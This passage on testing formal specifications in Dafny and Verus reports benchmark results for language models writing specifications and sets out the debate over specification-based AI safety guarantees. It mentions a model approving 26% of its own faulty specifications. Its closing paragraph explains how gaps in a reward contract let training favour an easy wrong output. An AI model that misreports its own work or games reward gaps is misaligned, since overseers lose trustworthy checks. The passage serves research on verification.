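The precondition needs its own tests. If no input can satisfy it, every program verifies, as with contradictory axioms. The contradiction is easy to spot in `requires a.Length > 0 && a.Length < 0`, but harder when it is spread over several long clauses. To rule it out, the author can pick one valid input and have Dafny prove that it satisfies the precondition. The author should also try several inputs that the precondition must allow and several that it must reject. Trying x = 3 would have exposed the unnecessary requirement in the division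 example.

*Mutation testing* changes a correct program and runs the verifier again. If the changed program gives wrong answers and still verifies, the specification has a gap. One such mutation adds a million to the result of a correct `Max`. A failed verification is less informative, because the specification may exclude the new behaviour or the changed program may only need a different invariant.

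Breen and colleagues tested their 250 specifications with programs that return a constant or an empty result. The test applied to 234 of the specifications, and none of the programs verified. Programs this simple need few annotations, so they probably didn't fail because of a missing invariant. The test would also have caught the exercise in Tan's thesis that accepted 0 for every input, but not the first contract for `Max`, which no constant can satisfy.

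Another option is to have two people or models write the specification independently. Dafny can then run the precondition and postcondition checks in both directions. Where the two specifications differ, the author can look for an output that satisfies only one of them and decide whether it is acceptable. Yan and colleagues suggest deriving one specification from the user's request and the other from the code. If the same model writes both, agreement is weaker evidence, because the model may have misunderstood the request the same way both times.

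Having a language model review the specification takes less work, but the model misses many errors. Agarwal and colleagues had GPT-5.3-Codex judge its own specifications, and it approved 49 of the 191 that compiled but failed a test (26%). A model also reviewed the 250 specifications for AxDafny's benchmark and flagged 14. One draft represented a set of chosen objects as a list that could contain the same object twice. If that reviewer also missed 26% of the errors, it overlooked about five faulty specifications. Fewer may remain in the benchmark, because Breen and colleagues also reviewed specifications by hand.

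### How well models write specifications

Agarwal and colleagues used these kinds of tests to build a benchmark of 581 Codeforces problems. The model reads a problem in ordinary English and writes a precondition and a postcondition for Verus, with a limit of $2.50 and 75 minutes per problem. Each specification is checked against about 230 test cases on average. The first column of results counts specifications that accepted every valid input and correct output. The second counts those that also rejected every invalid input and wrong output.

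| Model | Accepted all good cases | Passed all tests |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.4% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 76.6% | 57.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.7% | 51.1% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 29.1% | 25.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 31.8% | 24.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | 24.8% | 21.5% |

Nearly a fifth of all the specifications GPT-5.3-Codex wrote accepted every good case but also at least one bad one. The benchmark may have encouraged this, because the three sample cases the model could try its draft on were all good. Someone who uses a model to write specifications should probably give it bad cases as well.

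The three open models scored low partly because they had trouble with Verus itself, and many of their specifications didn't compile. The stronger models made fewer such errors. GPT-5.3-Codex seems to have understood many of the problems that it specified wrongly. For 187 of these problems, each input has only one correct answer and Agarwal and colleagues had the model's Python solutions. The model had solved 153 of them, or 82%.

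Chen and colleagues avoided the unfamiliar language by asking for specifications as Python functions, which a computer can run but a verifier can't use. The best model still passed only 47.0% of 2,494 single-function problems. Here too, most specifications that failed were too weak. Gemini 2.5 Pro's specifications accepted every good case for 88.1% of problems but rejected every bad case for only 52.8%. About half the failed test cases involved the types or ranges of inputs. Dafny would prevent many of the type errors, because each variable has a declared type.

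On 500 issues from real repositories, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best result, 20.2%, and its typical error was to write specifications that rejected correct behaviour. Its specifications accepted all the correct behaviour for 37.4% of issues and rejected all the faulty behaviour for 57.2%. The second figure overstates how good the specifications were, because a specification that rejects everything also rejects the faulty behaviour. Many specifications failed because the model misunderstood how the code depended on other parts of the repository.

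(Anyone comparing the two benchmarks should watch the word "completeness". Agarwal and colleagues use it for accepting everything good, and Chen and colleagues for rejecting everything bad.)

Newer models have replaced most of those tested, so current success rates are probably higher. But each rate may overstate how many specifications were right, because a specification can pass every test and still have a gap. Even flawed specifications have some use. When Qwen3-32B used its own specifications to choose among ten candidate programs, the share of problems it solved with its first choice rose from 71.2% to 73.9%.

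### The dispute over specification-based safety guarantees

Some researchers want to base the safety of advanced AI systems on formal specifications. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose a framework with three parts: a mathematical model of how the AI system affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves that the system meets the specification according to the model. They argue that tests alone cannot give enough assurance where a rare failure could be catastrophic. Yan and colleagues describe their method as a key element of such a system.

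Breen and colleagues, who build verification tools, warn that verified code can create misplaced confidence when its specification is incomplete, incorrect or different from what the user intended. Agarwal and colleagues write that as models get better at writing code and proofs, translating the user's intention into a specification becomes the bottleneck.

The proposal's supporters can reply that every method of assurance depends on some idea of what counts as safe. Even a test suite contains such an idea, spread across its expected results. A written specification, like a stated trusted base, is at least easier to examine and correct. That doesn't justify less testing, since Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs by reviewing and testing systems that already had proofs.

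How well the reply works depends on what the specification has to describe. The finished contract for `Max` is three lines long, and an author can test it in minutes. Ma and colleagues report that the median specification has 16 lines in DafnyBench and 117 in SWE-Proof, and those describe only software. A specification of acceptable effects on the world would have to define harm, which has no agreed formal definition. It would also need a model of the world containing many assumptions about the environment, and assumptions of that kind caused most of the bugs in the 2017 study. Guarantees therefore seem much more credible for narrow rules about a system's own actions, such as which tools it may call, than for a general promise that it will do no harm.

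Gaps in a specification are also more dangerous in training than in ordinary software. A programmer given the first contract for `Max` would almost certainly return the maximum anyway, because the name makes the purpose obvious. A reward based only on that contract gives the same score for returning the maximum as for returning 1,000,007, so training favours whichever is easier to prove.
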